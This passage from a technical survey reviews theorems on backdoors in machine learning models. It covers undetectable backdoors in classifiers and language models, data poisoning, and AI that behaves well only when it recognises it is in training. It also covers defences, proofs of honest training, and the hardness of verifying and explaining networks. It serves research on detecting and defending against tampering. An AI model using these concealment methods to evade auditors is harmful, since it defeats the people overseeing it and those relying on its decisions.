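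The theorem does not apply to ordinary networks, so it does not cover a bank that refuses to accept obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues add that known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are still far too inefficient to use, and that honest models containing obfuscated circuits are contrived. The result shows that access to the weights may not help an auditor when the supplier has a legitimate reason to make them unreadable.

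Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models, hiding the trigger in the wording of a prompt, but this version lacks non-replicability. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that if there are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, then some specially built language models respond harmfully to prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

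### Backdoors that even unlimited computing power would mostly miss

All these theorems assume the auditor has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues remove that assumption for a class of deep networks. They measure the total variation distance between the honest and tampered models, including all their weights. This is the largest possible gap between a test's probability of flagging a tampered model and its probability of flagging an honest one, however long the test takes. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance tends to zero as the models grow.

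The backdoor gives two quite different inputs almost the same output, rather than flipping a decision. The owner has a secret vector $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, and for every input $x$ the model's outputs on $x$ and $x+z$ are nearly equal. A system that recognises images by comparing their outputs would treat two different images as the same. The strength of the backdoor is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of inputs, divided by the largest gap the owner gets for any $x$.

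The network has to satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix of normally distributed numbers that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances only by bounded factors. The ratio between the largest and smallest factor is the distortion $\beta$.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

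Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem then gives

$$\text{distance}\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},\qquad \text{strength}\gtrsim\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The bound on the distance needs no cryptographic assumption. The bound on the strength assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could find $z$ by searching.

Suppose an image has 100 by 100 pixels, so $n=10{,}000$, and the first layer compresses it to $m=100$ values. The statistical distance between honest and tampered models is about 0.1, so an auditor who receives either kind with equal probability can guess which it is at most 55% of the time. The factor $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{nm}=1{,}000$ gives a strength of about $10^{27}$ before distortion.

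In a deep network, distortion can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and, at the usual setting, divide negative ones by 100. Each layer can therefore multiply $\beta$ by 100. With ten layers, the guaranteed strength falls to about $10^7$, and with 14 it falls below 1, even if the weights add no distortion. The real strength might be higher than the theorem guarantees. The second constraint also rules out most ordinary classifiers, which compress their data again in later layers to reach a small number of classes.

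A distance of 0.1 is also far from negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test achieves an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The auditor adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, the total for an honest model averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and tampering lowers it by about 100, which is too little to notice in one model. But if a firm had tampered separately with 2,000 models of this size, their average total would be about three standard errors too low. A regulator who could examine every model a firm had sold would therefore have a better chance of detecting the tampering than any one customer.

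Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, using a network whose first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 values. The network places a picture of an ankle boot closer to a visibly altered copy of itself than to a picture of another ankle boot. But at this size the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength below 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee for the demonstration.

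In separate tests on a single layer with $n=100$ and $m=10$, the secret vector produced an output nearly 200 million times smaller than the smallest found by three algorithms that lacked the secret. The theorem would guarantee a strength of only about 30. The tested backdoor is too strong for the statistical guarantee to hold, since a test with unlimited computing power could find it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every efficient test would still miss it, but they leave this open.

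A trainer could also use the secret $z$ honestly, by revealing it to prove that a model is theirs. Anyone could then check the claim by running the model on two inputs.

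## Theorems on defending against backdoors without finding them

Even if no efficient test can detect whether Snoogle tampered with the loan classifier, the bank may still be able to use it safely, because it only needs a trustworthy decision on each application. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this kind of defense to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without first detecting them.

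The undetectability theorems concern an auditor who has only the model and would have to find a trigger among all possible inputs. When a customer submits an altered application, the bank has the trigger. It can try to recognise the trigger, or make the decision without relying on the model's answer to that application. Before any application arrives, it can also demand proof that the model was trained honestly. Training the delivered model a little further is not a reliable defence, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to build signature-based backdoors that survive it.

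### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the recognition of triggers as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution gives the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
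4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random examples labelled by it. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability whatever the attacker does.

The trigger has to be random because the attacker could otherwise swap the roles of the two functions. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose the $f$ that outputs 1 at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at some other random input. Whether or not the function had a backdoor, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one input, together with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess. The random draw is still a restriction,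 since it excludes attackers whose method works only for triggers they choose.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class produce every possible combination of labels. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

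so defence succeeds when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\text{VC}$. With a VC dimension of $10^6$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the failure rate is of order $10^{-3}$. The constants in the proof guarantee only about 1.5%.

To do this, the defender repeatedly learns a new function from examples labelled by the one it received. The new functions vote on the suspicious input, and the defender raises the alarm if the majority disagrees with the function it received. Each training set contains about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, or 200 million in this case, which is few enough that most training sets contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ.

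The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. Any efficient learning algorithm can replace it, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Some efficiently defendable classes, however, are not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples, but the class is defendable because an attacker can't find an $f^*$ that closely resembles $f$. Their proof gives all parties access to a random oracle, and they conjecture that one-way functions would be enough.

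Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the right output everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the output there. The attacker then writes the wrong output for $x^*$ into the circuit and obfuscates it again. If the attacker wrote in the right output instead, the circuit would compute the original function, and obfuscation would hide the change. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the right output from the wrong one, so the defender can do little better than guess.

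Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and $f^*$ may differ from $f$ on at most one input in a trillion. The defender raises an alarm if an input takes 20 or more questions to reach its leaf. A random input reaches any particular leaf of that depth with probability at most $2^{-20}$, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so a random input triggers the alarm less than 0.1% of the time.

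If $x^*$ reached its leaf within 19 questions in both trees, every input with the same answers to those questions would also get different outputs from the two trees. There are at most 38 such questions, so the trees would differ on at least one in every $2^{38}$ (about 275 billion) inputs, a larger fraction than the attacker is allowed to change. The trigger must therefore reach a deep leaf in at least one of the trees. Since a random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in $f$, the trigger almost always reaches one in $f^*$, and the alarm goes off. The defence evaluates the tree only once.

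This method checks how the function arrived at its answer, but similar checks can miss backdoors in other kinds of circuit. Christiano and colleagues give a Boolean formula that agrees with the AND of two bits on every input except one. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger doesn't give any single gate an unusual combination.

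Language models have no obvious counterpart to the depth of a leaf. Voting doesn't require particular structure in language, but the proof needs about 1,000 votes to keep the chance of an unlucky vote below 1%, and each vote requires training a new model. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in AIs that might learn to behave well only when they recognise that they are in training. Voting may not help against such AIs, because a similar training process could produce the same behaviour in every new model.

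### Recovering the answer from other inputs

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a lecture at MIT, describes a way to use a calculator that gets some sums wrong. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $r$, has the calculator add $x+r$ and $y-r$, and repeats this with new values of $r$. If the errors are scattered at random, the most common result is probably right. The user never has to find out which sums the calculator gets wrong. Computer scientists call this random self-reduction, because it reduces one particular question to random questions of the same kind.

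A malicious manufacturer could defeat this simple version. The numbers $x+r$ and $y-r$ always add up to $x+y$, so if the calculator is wrong whenever the total is 7, it will be wrong for every choice of $r$ when $x+y=7$. The method can withstand deliberate tampering only if each query looks like a random input on its own. This is possible if a polynomial gives the correct answers.

Let $f$ be a polynomial of degree $d$ in several variables over a finite field. Suppose the delivered model $M$ agrees with $f$ on all but a fraction $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs. To find $f(x^*)$, the defender picks a random direction $b$ and queries $M$ at the $d+1$ points $x^*+b,\ x^*+2b,\ \dots,\ x^*+(d+1)b$. Along this line, $f$ is a polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable, so its values at $d+1$ points determine its value at $x^*$. For $d=2$,

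$$f(x^*) = 3f(x^*+b) - 3f(x^*+2b) + f(x^*+3b).$$

For example, let $f(u,v)=uv+u$, with arithmetic modulo 101, and let $x^*=(2,5)$. The right answer is 12, but a backdoored model might answer 50. The defender instead takes $b=(3,1)$ and asks about $(5,6)$, $(8,7)$ and $(11,8)$. The right answers are 35, 64 and 99, which give $3\times35-3\times64+99=12$. Each point is uniformly random on its own, so if $M$ is wrong on at most 1/9 of inputs, all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating this with new directions and taking the most common result makes an error as unlikely as the defender wishes.

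The bank only has to trust that the model is accurate, which it can check on random labelled examples. But it also has to know that the true function is a low-degree polynomial, or close to one, and that inputs are uniformly distributed. Neither condition is likely to hold for a loan classifier.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to real numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. Learning a quadratic polynomial in 100 variables from scratch requires finding 5,151 coefficients, whereas the defender needs only three queries per repetition and no new labelled data. However, the points on the line tend to lie far from $x^*$, so extrapolating to $x^*$ magnifies small inaccuracies. In this example, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about four billion times the error allowed in the model.

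Some magnification is unavoidable. In a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial $1-\|x\|^2$ equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 at all but a fraction $e^{-50}$ of points. A model that always outputs 0 is accurate almost everywhere whether the true function is 0 or this polynomial, so querying the model cannot determine whether the correct value at the centre is 0 or 1.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how to build an entire clean model for some functions of yes-or-no inputs. These functions are weighted sums of parities, where each parity depends only on whether the number of "yes" inputs in some group is odd. No parity in the sum may have a very small weight. Shallow decision trees are among these functions. The defender queries the delivered model to find out which parities matter, then measures their weights on its own labelled data. The new model is nearly the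 same whichever accurate model Snoogle delivered, so although it may still make mistakes, Snoogle can't choose which ones.

No method of this kind can help with every task. If the right answers followed no pattern, the bank could learn nothing about the answer to one input from the answers to others, and it might as well train its own model.

Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. For example, a defender with a question about a contract would have to turn it into several questions that each look random but whose answers together answer the original. Rephrasing the question is not enough, because every version would still be about the same contract, and an attacker could corrupt the answers to all of them.

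### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing requires less structure. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the most common answer has probability $p$, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

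$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. An applicant who moves the input by less than this can't change the decision. If $p$ is only 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and if the answers split evenly it is zero.

Larger changes can get past the defence, and an attacker who knows the noise level $\sigma$ can always plan for one. The lattice-based backdoor in the example with 400 altered coordinates has a key of length 40, which changes each of those coordinates by about 2. To certify a radius of 40 with $p=0.99$, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 17 in every coordinate, which would probably drown out the input.

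Goldwasser and colleagues proved a related result in 2022 for models that output a score between $-1$ and 1. Averaging the model's scores on noisy copies of an input limits how fast the output can change, whatever network Snoogle supplied. The bank can therefore smooth the model and then test whether it is still accurate. Their bound on the loss of accuracy grows in proportion to $\sigma$ and assumes that the true score changes slowly as the input changes.

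A stable answer can also be wrong. An attacker who wants a particular customer's application refused can corrupt the model's answers throughout a region around that application. Other applications almost never fall in this region, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. But nearly all the noisy copies of the customer's application fall in it, so smoothing returns the wrong decision and certifies it as stable.

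Smoothing works better for images and measurements than for text. A defender could delete or replace random words, but removing a single "not" can reverse the right answer. A trigger could also be a whole paragraph of the prompt, and noise strong enough to disrupt it might make the question unintelligible too.

### When a right answer is easier to get than an alarm

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares defenders who may only flag bad inputs with defenders who may also supply their own answers. It assumes an honest trainer and an attacker who looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, so its theorems do not cover backdoors.

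For classification, they prove that one kind of defence exists exactly when the other does. A defender who can work out the right label can compare it with the model's label and flag the input if the two differ. The same comparison would reveal the trigger in the polynomial example, because the model answers 50 and the recovered answer is 12. The defender can therefore notice a trigger when it arrives without having found it in advance.

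The comparison fails when a question has many right answers, because two good answers usually differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which every input has a difficulty level $k$, and a right answer is another valid input at level $k+\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ or higher. Answering inputs at level $k$ takes on the order of $k$ training examples. If the model trained on $K$ examples, an attacker can feed the model its own answers about $\sqrt K$ times and reach an input too hard for it.

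Encryption hides the difficulty levels, so the defender can't recognise such an input. But the defender can answer it correctly after drawing about $\sqrt K$ fresh examples, where $K$ is the number of examples the model was trained on. If $K$ is a million, that is about 1,000 fresh examples, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

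Most requests to a language model also have many acceptable answers, so comparing two answers is a poor way to flag bad prompts. But the theorem depends on specially constructed inputs and doesn't show that ordinary prompts are easier to answer safely than to flag.

Some tasks may allow neither kind of defence. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every classification task has at least one of a defence, a watermark that users can't remove, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary but fool every model that a defender with given resources could train. They also show that tasks with bounded VC dimension always have a defence, though in their setting the attacker chooses the inputs instead of receiving a random trigger.

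### Proving that training was honest

The bank could also require Snoogle to provide a succinct proof that it trained the model as agreed. Such a proof is a short file showing that a program produced a stated output from stated inputs. Checking the file takes far less time than running the program, and a zero-knowledge version keeps the data and weights secret. The guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

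The proof also has to cover the random numbers, or it would not rule out the backdoor in random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply these numbers, that Snoogle could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them together. In the last case, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others' strings, and the combined string is random if at least one server is honest. Properly drawn numbers would also prevent the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which depends on tampering with a random first layer.

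Proofs of training still take a lot of computation. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), early systems checked only randomly chosen training steps, and later ones covered image networks with tens of millions of parameters. *VeriLoRA* extended the proofs to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of a language model unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which also restricts training to a small set of weights, each step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove in the less demanding of two settings. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in about 0.2 seconds. But a proof of fine-tuning doesn't cover the base model, which may already contain a backdoor.

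Proving the entire training run of a large language model is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives estimates for models with up to 13 billion parameters, based on benchmarks of individual operations for one sequence of 512 tokens. A training set of a trillion tokens contains about two billion such sequences. Even at one second each, proving them in turn would take 62 years. For comparison, *ZKTorch* (2025) took 23 minutes to prove that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had computed an output correctly, which involves no training.

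Even a proof that took little computation would not protect the bank from bad data. Snoogle could add 1,000 invented applications that all contain the same unusual address and label them all "approve". Honest training on this data would probably produce a backdoor, and the proof of honest training would still be valid. Alam and Saalmann note that cryptography can make a dishonest party follow a protocol but can't make it use honest data. The bank could supply the data itself, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification is much harder when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power. In that case, the bank has no agreed training procedure to check Snoogle's work against.

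Proofs of training don't depend on the structure of the task, so in principle they apply to language models as well as to loan classifiers. But developers train language models on trillions of words, too many to check by hand, and many come from public web pages that anyone can write.

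## Proofs that verifying and explaining neural networks is hard in the worst case

An overseer who can't check how a developer trained a model can still examine the finished model and try to prove that it never gives a dangerous output, or to work out why it gives the outputs it does. Theorists have shown that no efficient method can do these things for every neural network unless P = NP. Unlike the theorems on backdoors, these results don't assume that anyone tampered with the model.

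### Verification is NP-complete

Verifying a neural network means checking whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. One property it checked was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network recommends a strong right turn. Here the region is a set of positions and speeds, and any other recommendation is forbidden. In the general problem, linear inequalities describe both the region and the forbidden outputs.

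Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The claim is correct, but their proof had gaps in both parts, which Sälzer and Lange found and filled in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

Showing that the problem is in NP requires a short witness for every "yes" answer. An input that produces the forbidden output consists of real numbers, and the original proof didn't show that a reasonable number of digits is always enough to write one down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass their input through instead of outputting 0. Given this list, the network is a linear function, so linear programming can find a suitable input that fits the list, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ such lists, so trying them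 all isn't a fast algorithm.

To show that the problem is NP-hard, one turns a 3-SAT formula into a network that can produce the forbidden output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has one input per variable and two kinds of parts:

- One ReLU per clause outputs 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it is violated. For "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$", it computes $\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2-x_3)$. A negated variable enters as $1-x$ instead of $x$.
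- Two ReLUs per variable compute $\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$, which equals $|x-\tfrac12|$. For inputs between 0 and 1, this reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and at 1.

The output is the sum of the variable parts minus the sum of the clause parts. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } x_3)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or not } x_2 \text{ or } x_3).$$

The corresponding network computes

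$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2-x_3)-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-x_3-1).$$

The region contains all inputs whose coordinates are between 0 and 1, and the forbidden output is $y=3/2$. The input $(1,0,0)$ satisfies both clauses and gives 3/2. The input $(1,1,0)$ violates the second clause and gives 1/2. The input $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ gives 0. An overseer who could always tell whether such a network can reach the forbidden value could therefore solve 3-SAT.

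The reduction needs the variable parts because setting every input to 1/2 makes every clause part output 0, whatever the formula. To exclude such inputs, the original proof used a different part, $\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\varepsilon)$, whose output had to stay between 0 and a small $\varepsilon$. But this part outputs the allowed value 0 at $x=\tfrac12$, so the reduction would have classed every formula as satisfiable. Katz and colleagues corrected this error in a later version.

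The network in the example has a single hidden layer and one output. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses needs only 1,600 ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Verification is therefore still hard in the worst case for shallow networks and for networks with coarse weights.

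Like any NP-hardness result, the theorem is about a family of cases, here all ReLU networks and all regions of this kind. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify.

### Verification with approximate bounds

Many verifiers give up exactness for speed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the usual relaxation, which computes bounds that are certain to contain the network's outputs. If the bounds exclude the forbidden output, the network is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

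The simplest way to get such bounds is to bound each part of the network separately. In the example, each variable part is at most 1/2 and each clause part is at least 0, so the output is at most 3/2. But this calculation gives the same bound for every formula with three variables, including unsatisfiable ones, so it can never rule out the forbidden output.

The construction also shows that accurate bounds are hard to compute. If a formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable, the network's maximum output is $n/2$. If it isn't, the maximum is at most $n/2-1$. In the unsatisfiable case, rounding each coordinate of an input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, gives a point that violates some clause, and that clause subtracts a penalty of 1 from the output. Moving a coordinate a distance $d$ away from its rounded value lowers its own term by $d$ and reduces the clause's penalty by at most $d$, so the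 output can't rise above $n/2-1$.

Any method that always estimated a network's maximum output with an error below 1/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap from 1 to 1,000, so no fixed margin of error makes the problem easy for all networks. The argument doesn't apply to a margin that grows in proportion to the range of the network's outputs.

### Explaining a single decision

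An overseer may also want to know why a model made a particular decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. The model takes $n$ yes-or-no features of a paper and returns yes or no. A rejected author could ask for three kinds of explanation:

- The minimum change is the smallest number of features that would have to be different for the decision to change. For example, the paper might need a better motivation and two fewer formulas.
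- A sufficient reason is a set $S$ of features such that every input that agrees with the author's paper on $S$ gets the same decision. For example, the model might reject every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- A counting query asks how many inputs with certain fixed features the model accepts. For example, it might accept only 1 in 20 of the papers that don't cite the journal.

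Another common explanation, the Shapley value, gives each feature a share of the credit for the output. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have the values in the actual input and the rest are random. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

This is the average change in the expected output when someone reveals feature $i$, if the features are revealed in random order.

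Exact counting belongs to the class #P, which also contains the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Knowing this count is enough to tell whether the formula can be satisfied, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones. The table combines results from Barceló and colleagues with the Shapley value results from Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* The last entry follows because a linear classifier is a network with no hidden layers.

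| Query | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | P | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The first three queries are easy to answer for linear classifiers because the features can be ranked by how much changing each one lowers the score. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when $5a+3b-2c+d\ge 4$, and the input is $a=1$, $b=1$, $c=0$, $d=1$, with a score of 9. Changing $a$ lowers the score by 5, $b$ by 3, $c$ by 2 and $d$ by 1. Changing $a$ alone leaves a score of 4, which still meets the threshold, but changing $a$ and $b$ leaves 1, so the minimum change is two features. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason, which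 is $a$ and $b$. Fixing $a$ alone allows the score to fall to 3, but fixing both keeps it at 6 or more.

For linear classifiers, only exact counting is hard. Barceló and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to any desired relative accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks, because it would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, which amounts to solving satisfiability.

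A decision tree can be easy to read but hard to summarise. Anyone can follow the path that led to a decision. It is also easy to check whether a set of feature values is a sufficient reason, meaning that it guarantees the decision, by looking for a leaf that has the opposite answer and is consistent with those values. But the features on the path may not be the smallest sufficient reason, and finding the smallest one is NP-complete.

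For a multilayer network, checking a sufficient reason is a verification problem in which the region contains the inputs that agree on the fixed features and the forbidden output is the opposite decision. Finding the smallest sufficient reason adds a search over sets of features, which gives the question the "there exists, for all" form of $\Sigma_2^p$ problems. Finding the minimum change that flips a decision is also hard, because it can encode a standard NP-hard graph problem. A network can have one input for each point of a graph and output "yes" if every line has at least one endpoint switched on. When all inputs are off, the minimum change is to switch on the smallest set of points that touches every line.

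Finding a sufficient reason that is only approximately the smallest is also hard in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows this for networks with continuous inputs, where the features outside $S$ may vary within some distance of their actual values. For every $\varepsilon>0$, finding a sufficient reason within a factor of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. With 10,000 features, this factor approaches 100 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which would allow a method to return almost 1,000 features when ten would do. The paper also considers a much weaker requirement, in which the other features take fixed default values. Checking a set then takes a single run of the network, but finding one within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest is still NP-hard. This bound is nearly as strong as possible, because the set of all $n$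 features is always within a factor of $n$ of the smallest.

These results, too, concern the worst case across all networks of the given type. Those on the smallest reasons apply only to methods that guarantee the size of the reason they find. Barceló and colleagues don't offer their measure as a definition of interpretability, which depends on what people can understand.

### Reasons with exceptions and reasons for all inputs

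A sufficient reason has to hold without exception, so it may include nearly every feature. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision for, say, 95% of random ways of filling in the other features. This gives shorter explanations, but they aren't easier to find. Checking a set now involves counting the fillings that preserve the decision, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest set for a ReLU network is hard for $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems solvable in NP with an oracle that compares such counts with a threshold.

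Fixing more features can also make a decision less certain. Suppose a model has two features and says "no" only when the first is 1 and the second is 0. It says "yes" to the input $(1,1)$. With neither feature fixed, a random input gets the same answer 75% of the time. Fixing the first feature lowers this to 50%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. An overseer therefore can't find a short reason just by removing features one at a time until no single removal is possible, because removing several at once might still work. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a probabilistic reason with no unnecessary features is NP-hard even for decision trees, although it takes polynomial time when no exceptions are allowed.

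All these explanations are local, meaning each concerns one decision. In 2024 Bassan, Amir and Katz studied global reasons, where the same set of features must determine the decision for every input. Any feature outside the set must then be completely redundant, so the set often contains nearly every feature.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but over all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible images, 15 were necessary. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that showed it couldn't be removed. The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could compare its leaves instead of testing billions of images. For systems described by circuits, Simas proves that checking whether even one input is redundant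 is co-NP-complete.

Global reasons are much easier to find under a definition by Bassan, Huang and Katz, which only requires a set of features to preserve the decision with high probability on average over all inputs. In the two-feature example, with all inputs equally likely, the average probability is 62.5% with no features fixed, 75% with the first fixed and 100% with both. They prove that fixing more features never lowers this average, so removing features one at a time does produce a set with no unnecessary members. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. Algorithms can also find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, whereas no bounded approximation is possible for a single decision.

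However, the calculation uses only the model's outputs on the data set, so it gives no guarantee for any other input. It may also be uninformative for data such as photographs. If a few pixels are enough to tell all the photographs in the set apart, those pixels count as a sufficient reason even if the model ignores them.

### Simple-looking models

An ensemble combines the votes of several models. Bassan and colleagues show that large ensembles of decision trees or linear classifiers are as hard to explain as multilayer networks on all five queries in the table. Making each tree or linear classifier tiny doesn't help, but using fewer trees does. For example, three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, so a program can check them all. The exception is the smallest sufficient reason query, which is NP-complete even for one tree.

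Two linear classifiers are enough to make explanation intractable. One can check that a weighted sum of features is at least some number, and the other that it is at most the same number. Both accept only when the sum equals that number exactly, and deciding whether any combination of features achieves this is the NP-complete problem Subset Sum.

Additive models are considered easy to interpret because they compute a separate function of each feature and add the results, so a person can plot each function to see what its feature contributes. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that the difficulty of explaining a prediction depends on the possible values of the features. If each feature has only a few possible values, finding the minimum change or the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time, whatever the functions are. If the features are continuous,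 both problems remain easy when the functions are smooth piecewise-polynomial curves but become hard when they are neural networks, where even finding the lowest value of a one-input function can be hard.

Checking whether a feature is redundant can be easier when inputs are continuous. Suppose a model with yes-or-no features says "yes" when $4a+6b+10c+d\ge 13$. The feature $d$ matters only if the other three contribute exactly 12. They can contribute 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 or 20, so $d$ is redundant even though its weight isn't zero. With 60 features, there could be $2^{59}$ combinations of the other features to consider, and the general problem is co-NP-complete. If the features vary continuously and the functions are smooth curves, the possible totals have no gaps, and the problem is in P.

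The difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on whether the model outputs a score or a decision. For additive models with smooth curves, Shapley values for the score are quick to compute, but the problem becomes #P-complete once the model turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold.

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use the additive structure to find smallest sufficient reasons when each function is a small neural network. Their algorithm first ranks the features by how far each could push the score towards the opposite decision. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features it has to fix. For 1,000 features, this search needs about ten verification queries, whereas a general network may require exponentially many. The hardness theorem still applies to the ranking stage, which has to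 verify the individual networks. This is feasible if they are small, but not in the worst case.

### Finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour

The explanations so far refer only to a model's inputs. In circuit discovery, interpretability researchers also search inside a network for the subnetwork that accounts for a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analysed this search for multilayer networks, treating every neuron as a separate component.

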